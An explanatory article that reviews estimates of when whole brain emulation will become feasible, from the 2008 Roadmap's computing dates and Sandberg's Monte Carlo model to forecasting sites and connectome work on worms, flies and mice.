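# Estimates of when whole brain emulation will become feasible

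## What an emulated brain is, and the 2008 Roadmap's computing dates

Whole brain emulation, informally called "uploading", is a proposed technology for copying a brain into a computer. Technicians would scan the brain in fine detail, build a software model from the scan, and run the model so that it behaves as the original brain did. Nobody has done this for a mammal, but people have been predicting for years when it will be possible. Much of what they have written goes back to *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute usually known as the Roadmap. The Roadmap estimated how much computing an emulated human brain would need, then extrapolated computer prices to find the year when somebody could afford it.

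The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, cells that signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. Signals pass between neurons at junctions called synapses, of which the brain has an estimated 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. The brain presumably stores memories largely in the pattern and strength of these connections, so proposals for emulation start with a scan detailed enough to show individual synapses.

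The term "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator lets one machine run another's programs by reproducing the other machine's low-level workings. Sandberg and Bostrom use "simulation" for a model that matches only a system's outward results, and "emulation" for one that also reproduces the internal causes of those results. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues), a survey of the field, keeps the distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the diarist's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either find the memory or report that there was none.

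Brains are noisy and very probably chaotic, so even two perfect copies would soon diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest that a model need not match the brain exactly, as long as its errors are smaller than the brain's own noise.

Emulating a brain requires a scan of it, a way to turn the scan into a model, and a computer to run the model. The experts Sandberg and Bostrom consulted thought the scan would need a resolution of about 5 nanometres within each slice of tissue and 50 nanometres from slice to slice. Turning the images into a model means tracing every neuron through them, finding its synapses, inferring from their appearance how they act, and assigning equations to describe the behaviour of each part. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, this requires a complete list of parts and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, but not a theory of how the brain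 produces thought.

The Roadmap's famous dates are for computers because, of the technologies emulation needs, only computers have a long and fairly steady price record. In 2008, the techniques specific to scanning brains had few researchers and little commercial demand, and Sandberg and Bostrom considered them the hardest part to forecast.

### What "feasible" can mean

A date for whole brain emulation could refer to any of several events: the year a research project can afford the hardware, the year somebody finishes a synapse-level scan of a human brain, or the year of the first generic or individual emulation. A generic emulation shows the full range of human behaviour and can learn as people do, but has no particular person's memories. An individual emulation keeps most of the memories and skills of one particular brain. (For an animal, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that people who knew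 the animal should be able to recognise it.) Decades could separate these events, so somebody who hopes for a backup copy of themselves, which requires an individual emulation, may have to wait long after the hardware becomes affordable.

The amount of computing needed depends on how much biology the model must include. Sandberg and Bostrom use a scale of emulation levels from 1, where abstract modules stand in for the brain, to 11, where the model follows quantum states in molecules. Level 4, the spiking network level, treats neurons as units that fire, joined by synapses with changing states. Level 5, the electrophysiology level, divides each neuron into compartments and tracks each compartment's voltages, currents and ion channels, the pores that let charged atoms through the cell's membrane. Level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules.

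Whole brain emulation assumes that below some level, further detail about the brain stops mattering. Computers have such a level, because one can predict what a program will do from its bits without following the currents in the chip. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that emulation would be infeasible if brains are like turbulent fluids, which have no such level because small eddies keep changing the large ones.

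Nobody knows where the cut-off lies in a brain. The Roadmap reports an informal poll from a workshop in Oxford in May 2007, where the consensus appeared to be levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models, and two suspected that at least the first emulations would need elements from levels 8 or 9, which describe protein complexes. John Fiala, who had introduced the scale at the workshop, thought that level 4 was the minimum for capturing what is specific to an individual brain, and that capturing everything neurons compute would probably take level 6 or finer. Others wanted at least level 5 for individual properties.

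This evidence is weak, because it comes from a show of hands among a dozen or so people who had come to Oxford to discuss brain emulation. But the estimated date depends heavily on their answer, since a single step on the scale can move it by decades.

### From a level to a year

For level 6, Sandberg and Bostrom divide the brain into 10¹⁶ compartments with about 100 chemicals to track in each, which makes 10¹⁸ quantities. They allow 1,000 arithmetic operations to update each quantity and 10,000 updates a second, so the computer has to perform 10²⁵ floating-point operations per second (FLOPS).

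From historical data, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that the computing power a dollar buys grows tenfold every 6.4 years for mass-produced commodity computers and every 3.7 years for supercomputers. They extended the two trends to get a later and an earlier date at which $1 million should buy enough speed, and separately calculated when it should buy enough memory.

| Level of emulation | FLOPS needed | Slow date (commodity computers) | Fast date (supercomputers) | Date for memory only |
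|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, spiking network | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 | 2019 |
| 5, electrophysiology | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 | 2019 |
| 6, with chemical concentrations | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 | 2029 |

The gap in years between one row and the next is the number of tenfold increases in computing required, multiplied by the years each increase takes. Level 5 needs 10,000 times as much computing as level 4, or four tenfold increases, which take about 26 years at the slow rate and 15 at the fast one. A "Manhattan project" with $1 billion has a thousand times the budget, equivalent to three tenfold increases, so Sandberg and Bostrom subtract about 19 years from the slow dates and 11 from the fast ones.

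The Roadmap's dates for memory are easy to mistake for its dates for speed. A level 5 model should fit into about 10,000 terabytes, and Sandberg and Bostrom expected $1 million to buy that much memory by 2019. Anyone who gives 2019 for level 5, or 2029 for level 6, as the year when computers become fast enough is citing the date for memory. The dates for speed are between 14 and 58 years later. Level 4 adds to the confusion because its date is 2019 for both memory and speed.

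Some of the Roadmap's totals don't match the factors behind them. The factors for level 4 (10¹⁵ connections, ten operations each, a thousand updates a second) multiply to 10¹⁹, ten times the printed total. The level 5 total is correct only if one counts compartments and ignores the ten variables inside each. Sandberg and Bostrom call their figures "quite debatable" and point out that a tenfold error moves a date by only about five years.

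The fast column has a bigger problem. Its heading gives a budget of $1 million, but its dates are for a budget of $100 million. Sandberg and Bostrom calibrated supercomputer prices on Roadrunner, a machine at Los Alamos that delivered about 10¹⁵ FLOPS in 2008 and cost about $100 million. If the performance available at that price grows tenfold every 3.7 years, it reaches 10¹⁸ FLOPS in 2019, 10²² in 2033 and 10²⁵ in 2044, which are exactly the dates in the fast column. A buyer with $1 million would have to wait about seven years longer, until about 2026 for level 4, 2041 for level 5 and 2052 for level 6. The slow column doesn't have this error; the price formula in the Roadmap's appendix reproduces its dates for $1 million.

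The single-year dates also look more precise than they are. The appendix gives growth rates for commodity computers ranging from tenfold every 3.5 years to tenfold every 8.7 years, in a cruder measure of speed than FLOPS. Depending on the rate used, the formula puts the slow date for level 4 anywhere from 2029 to 2063.

Sandberg and Bostrom's "rough conclusion" was that emulating a human brain should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is detailed enough. Their slow date for level 5 is 2068, so the conclusion holds only with the fast trend or a very large budget. With $1 billion, the slow date becomes 2049, just before mid-century.

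Each of these is the earliest date at which the hardware would be available, assuming computing keeps getting cheaper at its past rate. The dates don't depend on progress in microscopy, and they don't estimate when anyone will have scanned a human brain or when neuroscientists will know which equations to apply to the scan.

### The dates against real computers

By 2024, computing prices had followed the Roadmap's commodity trend more closely than its supercomputer trend. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, reached 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOPS that year, and Zanichelli and colleagues give $600 million as the typical cost of a supercomputer in its class, or 2.9 billion FLOPS per dollar. For 2024, the Roadmap's commodity formula predicts 1.1 billion FLOPS per dollar and its supercomputer formula predicts about 216 billion. Actual computing per dollar was therefore two or three years ahead of the commodity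 trend and seven or eight years behind the supercomputer trend, even after correcting the latter for its budget.

At El Capitan's price, the 10¹⁸ FLOPS needed for level 4 cost about $345 million. If prices keep falling at the slow rate, $1 million will buy that much computing in about 2041, a year before the table's date. The slow column is also consistent with what larger budgets have bought. It implies that $1 billion would buy level 4 speed by 2023, and by 2024 a machine that fast existed for less.

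Nvidia's H100, a processor that many AI data centres use, performs about 67 trillion FLOPS in 32-bit arithmetic, so level 4 takes about 15,000 of them. For the whole set to cost $1 million, each chip would have to sell for $67. At El Capitan's price, one chip's worth of computing costs about $23,000.

At that price, Level 5 would cost $3.4 trillion. At the slow rate, the cost would fall to $1 billion in about 2047, so "before mid-century" still holds for a buyer with $1 billion, though only by about three years.

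This test is rough because it uses one machine and a typical price rather than a recorded sale. Sandberg and Bostrom also used 2007 dollars, and adjusting for inflation would put real computers another year or so ahead of the slow trend. A larger uncertainty is what to count as an operation. Supercomputer rankings use 64-bit arithmetic, while AI companies often quote 16-bit figures, which are much higher. Zanichelli and colleagues give a theoretical 10²⁰ FLOPS at 16 bits for Colossus, the AI company xAI's cluster of 100,000 H100s. At 67 trillion FLOPS per chip, the same cluster would reach 6.7 × 10¹⁸, fifteen times less. The higher figure depends on circuits that multiply dense blocks of numbers. AI models consist largely of such multiplications, but a brain's wiring is sparse and irregular, so the lower figure is probably the better guide.

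Memory and communication between chips may be tighter constraints than processing speed, because a computer also has to store the state of every synapse and carry spikes between chips. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak processing speed has grown about threefold every two years, while the rate at which memory delivers data has grown only 1.6-fold and the rate at which chips exchange data 1.4-fold. Sandberg and Bostrom expected that by 2019, $1 million would buy the 8 petabytes of memory needed for level 4. El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, although it is a more expensive kind than the one they priced.

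The largest attempt so far ran into these limits. In 2024 Wenlian Lu and colleagues at Fudan University in China published a simulation with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs). The neurons were simple spiking units, roughly level 4. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the program ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often the neurons fired. Each processor had 16 gigabytes of memory, for a total of about 0.22 petabytes. Schons writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the team had to cut the synapses to an average of about 600 per neuron, five to ten times fewer than in a real brain, and that the run covered about five minutes of brain time.

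Sandberg and Bostrom allow an emulation to run at a different speed from the original, so the model's slowness does not disqualify it. Its wiring makes it a simulation by the definitions above. No human connectome exists, so Lu and colleagues inferred the connections from MRI and other scans that divide the brain into cubes 3 millimetres across, each holding something like two million neurons. The model reproduced some of the brain activity that a scanner recorded during a visual task, with a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex. It shows that people can assemble hardware on nearly the right scale before they have the scan an emulation needs.

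Most of these estimates assume that the computer updates every synapse at every time step, typically 10,000 times a second, although most synapses are idle at any given moment. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that updating a synapse only when a spike arrives could cut the computing by a couple of orders of magnitude, though by less in dense networks where many neurons fire at once. At the slow rate, a cut of two orders of magnitude would bring the date forward by 13 years. The memory requirement would stay the same, because idle synapses still have to be stored.

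Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) model each neuron as five compartments with their own ion channels, and each synapse as weakening or strengthening briefly with use. Their newer estimate of the computing demand, published on *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website that accompanies their survey, is about 10¹⁹ FLOPS and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory for a human-scale run. A more exact figure in circulation for the five-compartment model is 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPS, or about eight times the speed of El Capitan.

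This model has compartments and ion channels, so it belongs at level 5. Its computing requirement is about 700 times lower than the 10²² FLOPS Sandberg and Bostrom estimated for that level. With the lower figure, the date when $1 million would buy enough computing power moves from 2068 to about 2050 on the slow trend, and from 2033 to about 2023 on the fast trend. The fast date has already passed, but at El Capitan's price that much computing power would cost nearly $5 billion. For a budget of $1 billion, the slow trend now gives a date of about 2031.

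Most of that gain comes from what the newer model leaves out. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed 10¹⁵ compartments, or 10,000 per neuron, while the newer model has five per neuron. Five may be enough to capture how a neuron's branches combine their inputs, but Zanichelli and colleagues warn that highly detailed models could need hundreds. Their model also omits the brain's non-neuronal cells, the chemicals that adjust whole circuits at once, and the lasting changes in synapses that underlie learning. An emulation built this way could not form new memories. A generic emulation must be able to learn as people do, so a computer that met the 2025 figure would still be running something less than a generic emulation.

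## Probability distributions over the arrival date

A project that could afford the computer would still need the brain scan and the neuroscience, and nobody knows how long those will take. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) combines all three in one estimate. A Monte Carlo model gives each unknown a range of possible values, draws one value at random from each range, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results serves as a probability distribution.

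### How one run produces a date

Each run starts by drawing a level of emulation from a bell curve centred on detailed electrophysiology (roughly level 5). Sandberg took this centre from a small poll at the 2007 Oxford workshop, which also influenced the Roadmap's dates. The level determines how many FLOPS the emulation needs. The run then draws a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely, and a curve for the future price of computing. The hardware date is the first year the budget buys enough computing power to run one emulation in real time.

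The scanning and neuroscience dates both depend on when serious research begins, by which Sandberg means a shift from exploratory scans of small samples to an industrial effort aimed at whole brains. The model assumes this shift happens within 30 years of 2014. Scanning then takes 10 years on average, about as long as the Human Genome Project, with a standard deviation of 10 years. About one draw in six from that bell curve is negative, and the model drops the minus sign. The time needed to learn how to turn a scan into a working model has a broader distribution, with a standard deviation of 30 years. The emulation arrives when the last of the three is ready.

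As an invented example, suppose one run of the model draws level 5, which needs 10²² FLOPS, and a budget of $100 million. The project then needs 10¹⁴ FLOPS per dollar, which the run's price curve reaches in 2058. Serious research begins in 2028, scanning takes 12 years and the neuroscience takes 25, so they are ready in 2040 and 2053. The emulation arrives in 2058, when the hardware becomes the last of the three to be ready. If the neuroscience had taken 40 years, the emulation would have arrived in 2068.

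### What 100,000 runs gave

Sandberg ran the model 100,000 times. Among the runs that ended in an emulation, 2.4% produced it before 2040, a quarter before 2053, half before 2064 and three quarters before 2080. Hardware was the last technology to arrive in 56% of those runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

How much warning people would get depends on which technology comes last. If hardware is last, researchers will already have emulated smaller animals and will be waiting for a computer powerful enough for a human brain. If neuroscience is last, the field might seem stuck for decades and then succeed suddenly, when computers are cheap enough to run many copies of an emulation at once.

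The median of 2064 covers only the runs in which emulation succeeds. In 20% of all runs, the price of computing levels off before the project can afford the machine. When those runs are included, only 40% of runs have produced an emulation by 2064, and the median moves to the early 2070s. Sandberg warns against treating the 20% as a serious estimate of the chance that emulation is impossible. The model also assumes that brains are computable and that a scan can capture what matters.

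### The price curve

To make each price curve, Sandberg resampled a historical data set on computing, compiled by Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee in 2006, and fitted an S-curve to the sample, which rises quickly at first and then flattens towards a ceiling. In earlier versions of the paper he used a 2001 data set by the economist William Nordhaus, and in an appendix he tries an exponential curve, which has no ceiling.

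| Price curve | Median, if emulation arrives | Middle half of successful runs | Runs where hardware never suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve, Koh and Magee's data | 2064 | 2053 to 2080 | 20% |
| S-curve, Nordhaus's data | 2059 | 2047 to 2074 | 51% |
| Exponential | 2115 | 2101 to 2129 | None, given enough time |

The median arrival date appears earlier with Nordhaus's data than with Koh and Magee's, largely because the median excludes failed runs. With Nordhaus's data, 51% of runs fail, so there is no median when all runs are counted. By 2059, about 25% of all runs have succeeded with Nordhaus's data, compared with roughly 30% with Koh and Magee's.

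The figures for which technology comes last have the same problem. With Nordhaus's data, hardware comes last in only 32% of cases, which makes it look much less important than in the main version. That 32% must be a share of successful runs, since hardware never suffices in 51% of all runs. When the failed runs are included, hardware comes last or never suffices in about two thirds of runs with either data set.

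The S-curves also barely constrain where computing will end up. For the year 2100, the middle 90% of Sandberg's main curves run from 1.3 × 10⁹ to 3 × 10⁴⁶ million instructions per second per dollar, a spread of 37 orders of magnitude. The top of that range is physically absurd, because one dollar would have to buy hundreds of kilograms of computer working at the theoretical limit Sandberg cites, about 10⁵⁰ bits per second for a kilogram of matter. The top hardly affects the arrival dates, because an emulation needs far less computing power, but the bottom determines how many runs fail.

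*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains why such fits go wrong. Early data from an S-curve show how fast it is growing but contain almost no information about its ceiling. In one of the paper's examples, four curves with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 are identical until each nears its own ceiling, so they could not be told apart even with perfect early data. Fits to early data also tend to put the slowdown too close to the present. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the midpoint as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think growth meets resistance early. By that rule, the 2014 model probably has too many runs in which hardware never suffices.

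In *Computing cost floor soon*, Robin Hanson, an economist who has written at length about a future economy of emulations, criticized the ceiling on economic grounds. He was responding to the version with Nordhaus's data, in which costs approach their floor by about 2040. He found it "crazy implausible" that artificial computing would soon stop getting cheaper forever while still costing far more than a biological brain. He also objected that the model never lets budgets grow, which amounts to assuming that economic growth stops. Budget growth matters more for whether emulation ever arrives than for when, because a budget growing at 3% a year takes 78 years to grow tenfold, whereas the same gain takes 6.4 years under the Roadmap's slower price trend.

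The exponential curve removes the ceiling but delays the median by 51 years, because a single exponential has to fit the whole history of computing, including long periods of slower growth, and so misses the speed-up after 2000 that the S-curves capture. It is a poor test of Hanson's objection because it changes the near-term growth rate as well as the ceiling.

Given actual computer prices, 2115 looks too late. Running a level 5 emulation on a mid-range budget of $32 million would require about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOPS per dollar. Computers would reach that in about 2056 if FLOPS per dollar grew from El Capitan's 2024 level at the Roadmap's slow rate. With the lower computing requirement that Zanichelli and colleagues published in 2025, the date would be about 2038.

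If hardware arrives that early, the date will depend on the other two technologies in most runs. This would fit the judgement in *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues, that the main barrier is experimental data, not hardware. But it would also make the model less informative, because its neuroscience dates have the least evidence. For scanning, forecasters can at least look at how long other projects took to scale up a measuring technique. Sandberg doubts they can do the same for interpreting the scans, because nobody will know which past projects that work resembles until it is well under way.

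The model also has simpler gaps. Its budget covers only computing, so no run fails for lack of money to pay for the scan. Electricity is assumed to be free, although in some runs a single emulation needs more power than the whole world generated in 2010. Scanning and neuroscience start on the same date but otherwise progress independently, although better scans would presumably speed up the neuroscience. Sandberg acknowledges these limits and describes the model as in many ways a combination of "the author's own guesses". It is mainly useful for showing which guesses matter. Changing the price curve moves the median by half a century, about twice the width of the middle half of the main results.

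### Forecasting sites

Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, posted a question on the same event in 2019, *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* By October 2025, 173 forecasters had answered, and their median prediction was November 2073. Metaculus gives a range of January 2042 to 2207 around that median.

The Metaculus median is close to Sandberg's when his failed runs are included, but the two distributions are very different. Metaculus's ranges cover the middle half of the pooled forecast, so its users put a 25% chance on emulation before 2042, when very few runs of Sandberg's model have reached it. They put another 25% on after 2207, or perhaps never. Some of the early probability may come from people who expect advanced AI to do the research, a possibility Sandberg's model leaves out.

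It is also unclear whether forecasters are predicting a generic emulation or one of a particular person, since a brain "successfully emulated in full" could be either. The criteria for a related Metaculus question, *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route*, are a little more specific. They require a "viable (functioning, lasting, sane, etc.) emulated human" based on a simulation of the connectome, but the emulation would not have to remember anyone's life.

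The question stays open until 2100 and may not resolve until 2300, so most of the forecasters will be dead before anyone can score them. They therefore have little to gain from careful research or from updating an old forecast. Another Metaculus snapshot has a median of March 2073, with the same 173 forecasters. An eight-month shift with no new participants is not evidence about neuroscience. Estimates also drift on a companion question about what an hour of the emulation's experience will cost, Metaculus' *If and when the first whole human brain is successfully emulated* (2019). One copy has a median of $7,223 and another has $5,306, both from 41 people. The date question is best read as a survey of people who like forecasting, and it mainly shows how much they disagree.

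Manifold, where users bet play money, is noisier still. *Will a successful human brain uploading technology be developed* had 10 traders and a 10% chance of success before 2040. *Will a human brain (mind) be successfully uploaded into a computer* had 15 traders and a 74% chance before 2075. The second market requires the upload to have the person's memories, personality, consciousness and sense of self, and at least ten signatories to endorse the claim. These conditions are much stricter than anything in the title of the Metaculus question, so the probability should be lower, but it is higher than the roughly 50% that Metaculus users put on emulation by about the same date. With so few traders, one or two enthusiasts can set the price.

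### An optimist's revision

In *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014), written in 2013, Eth, Foust and Whale used scenarios instead of a simulation to assess whether emulation was plausible by 2063. They added a fourth requirement, a simulated body and environment, to the scan, the model and the computer. They were most uncertain about whether engineers would develop tiny probes that can record from neurons in a living brain, and whether the culture around emulation would be cooperative or competitive. They built four scenarios from these two uncertainties and thought the most likely was one in which emulation arrives and people use it for "moderately cooperative ends".

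The most likely of four scenarios can have a probability well under 50%, so this doesn't necessarily mean that emulation will probably exist by 2063. The forecast also depends on the probes. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that emulation is unlikely without them, because much of the brain's information processing happens inside cells and researchers would need to observe large numbers of synapses working in living tissue, which a scan of a dead brain can't show.

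Eth has since become much more pessimistic, at least about emulation arriving before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks and is not copied from a brain. The evidence is a comment under Manifold's *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?* The commenter links both papers as previous work, and another user addresses the commenter as DanielEth. Drawing on an essay by the AI researcher Steve Byrnes, Eth argues that evolution did not design neurons to be easy to understand. Neurons probably affect one another through many "side channels" besides their obvious signals, and an emulation would have to get all the important ones right. For emulation to come first, researchers would also have to finish checking these channels before anyone used the same knowledge to build a brain-inspired AGI.

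In the comment, Eth gives emulation about a 3% chance of arriving before any other kind of AGI, and about a 1% chance of doing so by 2053. The market is conditional on no AGI by 2053, which Eth thought about 40% likely, so Eth divides 1% by 40% to get 2.5%. The market, with seven traders, was at 38%. Sandberg's model, which also leaves out AGI, produces an emulation by 2053 in 20% of all runs, eight times Eth's 2.5%. Eth gives no odds in the comment for emulation after AGI, and so does not directly withdraw the 2013 scenario, which allowed emulation to arrive as late as 2063 and did not require it to come first.

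## What worm, fly and mouse research implies for the date

Sandberg had little evidence about how long it would take to turn a brain scan into a working model, but research on small animals now provides some. Scientists have had a connectome of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* since 1986, and forty years later nobody has convincingly emulated the worm.

### The worm

The worm *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long and has about 300 neurons. John White and colleagues spent 15 years tracing them through electron microscope images, largely by hand, and published a map with about 5,000 chemical synapses.

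Several groups then tried to build a working model from the map. In 2004 a team at Hiroshima University produced a virtual worm that reacted to pokes on the head. The team knew the wiring but not the neurons' electrical properties. As a worm researcher recounted in the magazine Asterisk in 2025, the team used machine learning to find values for those properties that gave the right reaction. OpenWorm, an open-source project that began in 2011, built a virtual worm that can crawl, but a lack of data has since held the project back.

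Also in 2011, David Dalrymple was starting a project at MIT called Nemaload, in which he planned to switch neurons on and off with light in living worms, thousands of times, and record how the other neurons responded. In comments on the forum LessWrong, he expected to finish in two or three years, and put the chance of a complete working simulation at 76% by June 2014 and 99.8% by the start of 2020. He agreed that these figures probably reflected the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take, but he didn't change them. Another commenter, judging by how PhD projects usually go, was 90% sure that nobody would emulate the worm by 2015. Dalrymple abandoned Nemaload in 2012, and nobody had emulated the worm by 2015.

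Dalrymple was right about why the problem was hard. He compared a connectome to a circuit diagram that shows the wires but not the component symbols. Electron microscopes work on dead, sliced tissue, so they can't measure how strongly a synapse acts, what makes a neuron fire, or how either changes as the animal learns. The traditional way to measure these properties is to attach an electrode to each cell, which is feasible for about three neurons at a time.

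In 2023 Randi and colleagues tested how well the worm's wiring predicts its activity. They activated neurons in the head with light and watched how the others responded, measuring 23,433 pairs of neurons. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, signals often flowed differently than the anatomy predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses. Eth worries about this kind of "side channel".

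Recordings from living worms are still sparse. In one of the largest sets, Atanas and colleagues filmed about 150 neurons, half the total, in each of some 60 crawling worms. Each session lasted 16 minutes and captured fewer than two images a second. Simeon and colleagues pooled recordings from 284 worms and trained neural networks to predict what the neurons would do next. The predictions held for up to about 20 seconds. They estimate that extending this to about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

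BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, is one of the most advanced worm models. It simulates 136 neurons in detail and connects them to a virtual body with 96 muscles, so the worm's movements change what it senses. The virtual worm zigzags towards a chemical that attracts it, but it has no other behaviours. Zhao and colleagues checked five neurons against electrical measurements and tuned the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings. Many different synapse settings can produce similar activity, so the match doesn't show that BAAIWorm is an emulation rather than just a simulation.

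Forecasters disagree about when somebody will emulate the worm *C. elegans*. The page for Metaculus' *Will a exascale volume of connectome be mapped and revealed to the* (2021) lists two worm forecasts, as they stood in October 2025. One gives a 33% chance that somebody will upload the worm before 2030 "to the satisfaction of top computational neuroscientists". The other, from only ten people, has a median of 2063 for a model that reproduces all the worm's behaviour with 90% accuracy, ten years before the site's median for emulating a human brain. Metaculus users also put a 25% chance on a human emulation before 2042, but this second worm forecast doesn't reach 25% until 2044. Those two forecasts can't both be good unless a human brain is easier to emulate than a worm.

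The worm may be harder to emulate than one would expect from its 300 neurons. Schons points out that its head swings by nearly twice its own width every second, which makes individual neurons very difficult to track. Many of its neurons also use graded signals instead of spikes, and nobody has funded a large, dedicated project to emulate it. The forty-year gap is therefore a poor guide to how long a well-funded project would take with another animal, but it is strong evidence that a complete scan can precede an emulation by decades.

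### The fly

In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a connectome of a female fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. The same year Philip Shiu and colleagues at Berkeley turned it into a working model. Each virtual neuron adds up its inputs, which leak away over time, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection, and software predictions of each neuron's transmitter determine whether it excites or inhibits its neighbours. Shiu and colleagues fitted only one number, the strength per synapse, which they chose so that a strong sugar signal would drive a feeding neuron to about 80% of its maximum firing rate.

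The researchers then activated the model's taste neurons and the neurons that sense antenna movement. They compared the results with recordings from real flies and with experiments that silenced or activated the same neurons. The model got 91% of 164 predictions right. This is good evidence that wiring alone can explain a lot about some circuits, which worm research had given little reason to expect.

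But these were well-studied circuits for feeding and grooming, and the rest of the virtual brain was mostly silent. The model leaves out spontaneous firing, direct electrical links between neurons and the chemicals that adjust whole circuits. Its synapses never change, so it can't learn. The worm researcher in Asterisk concludes that it "isn't really a simulation", and Shiu also calls it extremely simplified.

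In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is a senior scientist, connected this model to a virtual fly body that another group had built. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the virtual fly walked, groomed itself and searched for food. It could not form memories. The team had no scan of the original fly's body, so it couldn't trace the motor neurons to their muscles and had to infer which brain activity should produce which movement. This makes it hard to know how much of the walking comes from the fly's wiring.

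Nexithon Technologies gives the embodied fly a "behavior accuracy" of 91%. The 2024 model got the same score on its feeding and grooming predictions, so the figure probably isn't a new measurement of the embodied fly's behavior. The company also argues that wiring matters more than the details of individual neurons. That may be true of grooming, but the model can't learn, so it can't be used to test what learning requires.

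Janelia's newer *Male CNS Connectome* fills part of the gap between brain and body by mapping all the neurons in the brain and nerve cord of a single male fly. The nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord, contains the motor neurons for the legs and wings. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the map's publication and called it the largest brain map to date, although the data had been available since 2025. The map has 166,700 neurons and 124.2 million connections, but only 40% of the connections have proofread neurons at both ends. Within days of the announcement, hobbyists were using the map to control characters in Minecraft and Doom. The map itself doesn't reproduce any behaviour and, like the female map, doesn't record how synapses change when a fly learns.

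### What a mouse connectome would cost

Proofreading the male fly map, which means correcting the errors software makes when it traces neurons, took an estimated 44 person-years. Schons reports that proofreading a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron. At 40 hours each, the about 70 million neurons in a mouse brain would take about 1.4 million person-years.

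In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging for a mouse connectome would cost $200 million to $300 million, with 20 electron microscopes running for about five years, and that proofreading would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. The whole project would take up to 17 years. Schons now thinks three advances could cut the project to about five years and $100 million.

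In expansion microscopy, researchers infuse brain tissue with a polymer that swells and pulls the tissue apart evenly. Light microscopes blur details closer together than about 200 nanometres, so most earlier connectomes required electron microscopes. After a twentyfold expansion, details that were 10 nanometres apart in the original brain are about 200 nanometres apart, so a light microscope can distinguish them. Researchers can also stain particular proteins in different colours, which helps them identify types of neuron and synapse.

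Tavakoli and colleagues used 16-fold tissue expansion to image about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours, in enough detail to trace its neurons. At that speed, one microscope would need more than 300 years to image a mouse brain, and finishing in five years would require about 70 microscopes.

Protein barcodes make the tracing easier. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) describes a method from the non-profit E11 Bio that makes each neuron produce a random combination of 18 proteins. Antibodies label the proteins, and software can then match pieces of the same neuron even where the image between them is unclear. In a test on a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, the barcodes made automatic tracing eight times as accurate as tracing with a single colour. Eighteen proteins allow 262,144 combinations, so in a whole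 mouse brain about 270 neurons would share each barcode. E11 Bio hopes to reach millions or billions of combinations.

The third advance is PATHFINDER, a program that Google Research released in May 2025. When tracing software proposes to join two fragments, PATHFINDER estimates whether the result looks like a real neuron, based on thousands of examples that people have checked. According to Schons, PATHFINDER reduces human proofreading about 80-fold.

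Dividing each estimate by 70 million neurons shows how much further prices have to fall:

| Estimate for a mouse | Total | Per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Proofreading at the current rodent price | $70 billion | $1,000 |
| Proofreading, Wellcome Trust (2023) | $7 billion to $21 billion | $100 to $300 |
| Proofreading at the current price, cut 80-fold | $875 million | $12.50 |
| Whole connectome, Schons | $100 million | $1.40 |

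The Wellcome estimate already assumed that proofreading would become much cheaper. Even with PATHFINDER's full 80-fold saving, proofreading alone would cost almost nine times Schons's budget for the entire map. His budget therefore requires nearly complete automation, and even on that assumption, he says elsewhere in the same essay that a first mouse connectome would cost in the "low hundreds of millions". His budget is also close to E11 Bio's target, a 100-fold cost reduction by the end of 2029. Data storage could exceed the budget too. Payne estimates that keeping the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost over $1 billion, so the images would have to be compressed as they came in.

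The long-term trend is much slower than this. The cost of mapping a neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on small animals, a roughly tenfold drop every 18 years. At that pace, getting from $1,000 to $1.40 would take 50 years. But costs can fall suddenly when software improves. Proofreading a fly neuron took 11.2 hours in 2018 and 19 minutes by 2021. Metaculus users gave a 58% chance that somebody would publish an "exascale" connectome by June 2031. A mouse brain imaged at 10 nanometres would produce about an exabyte of data.

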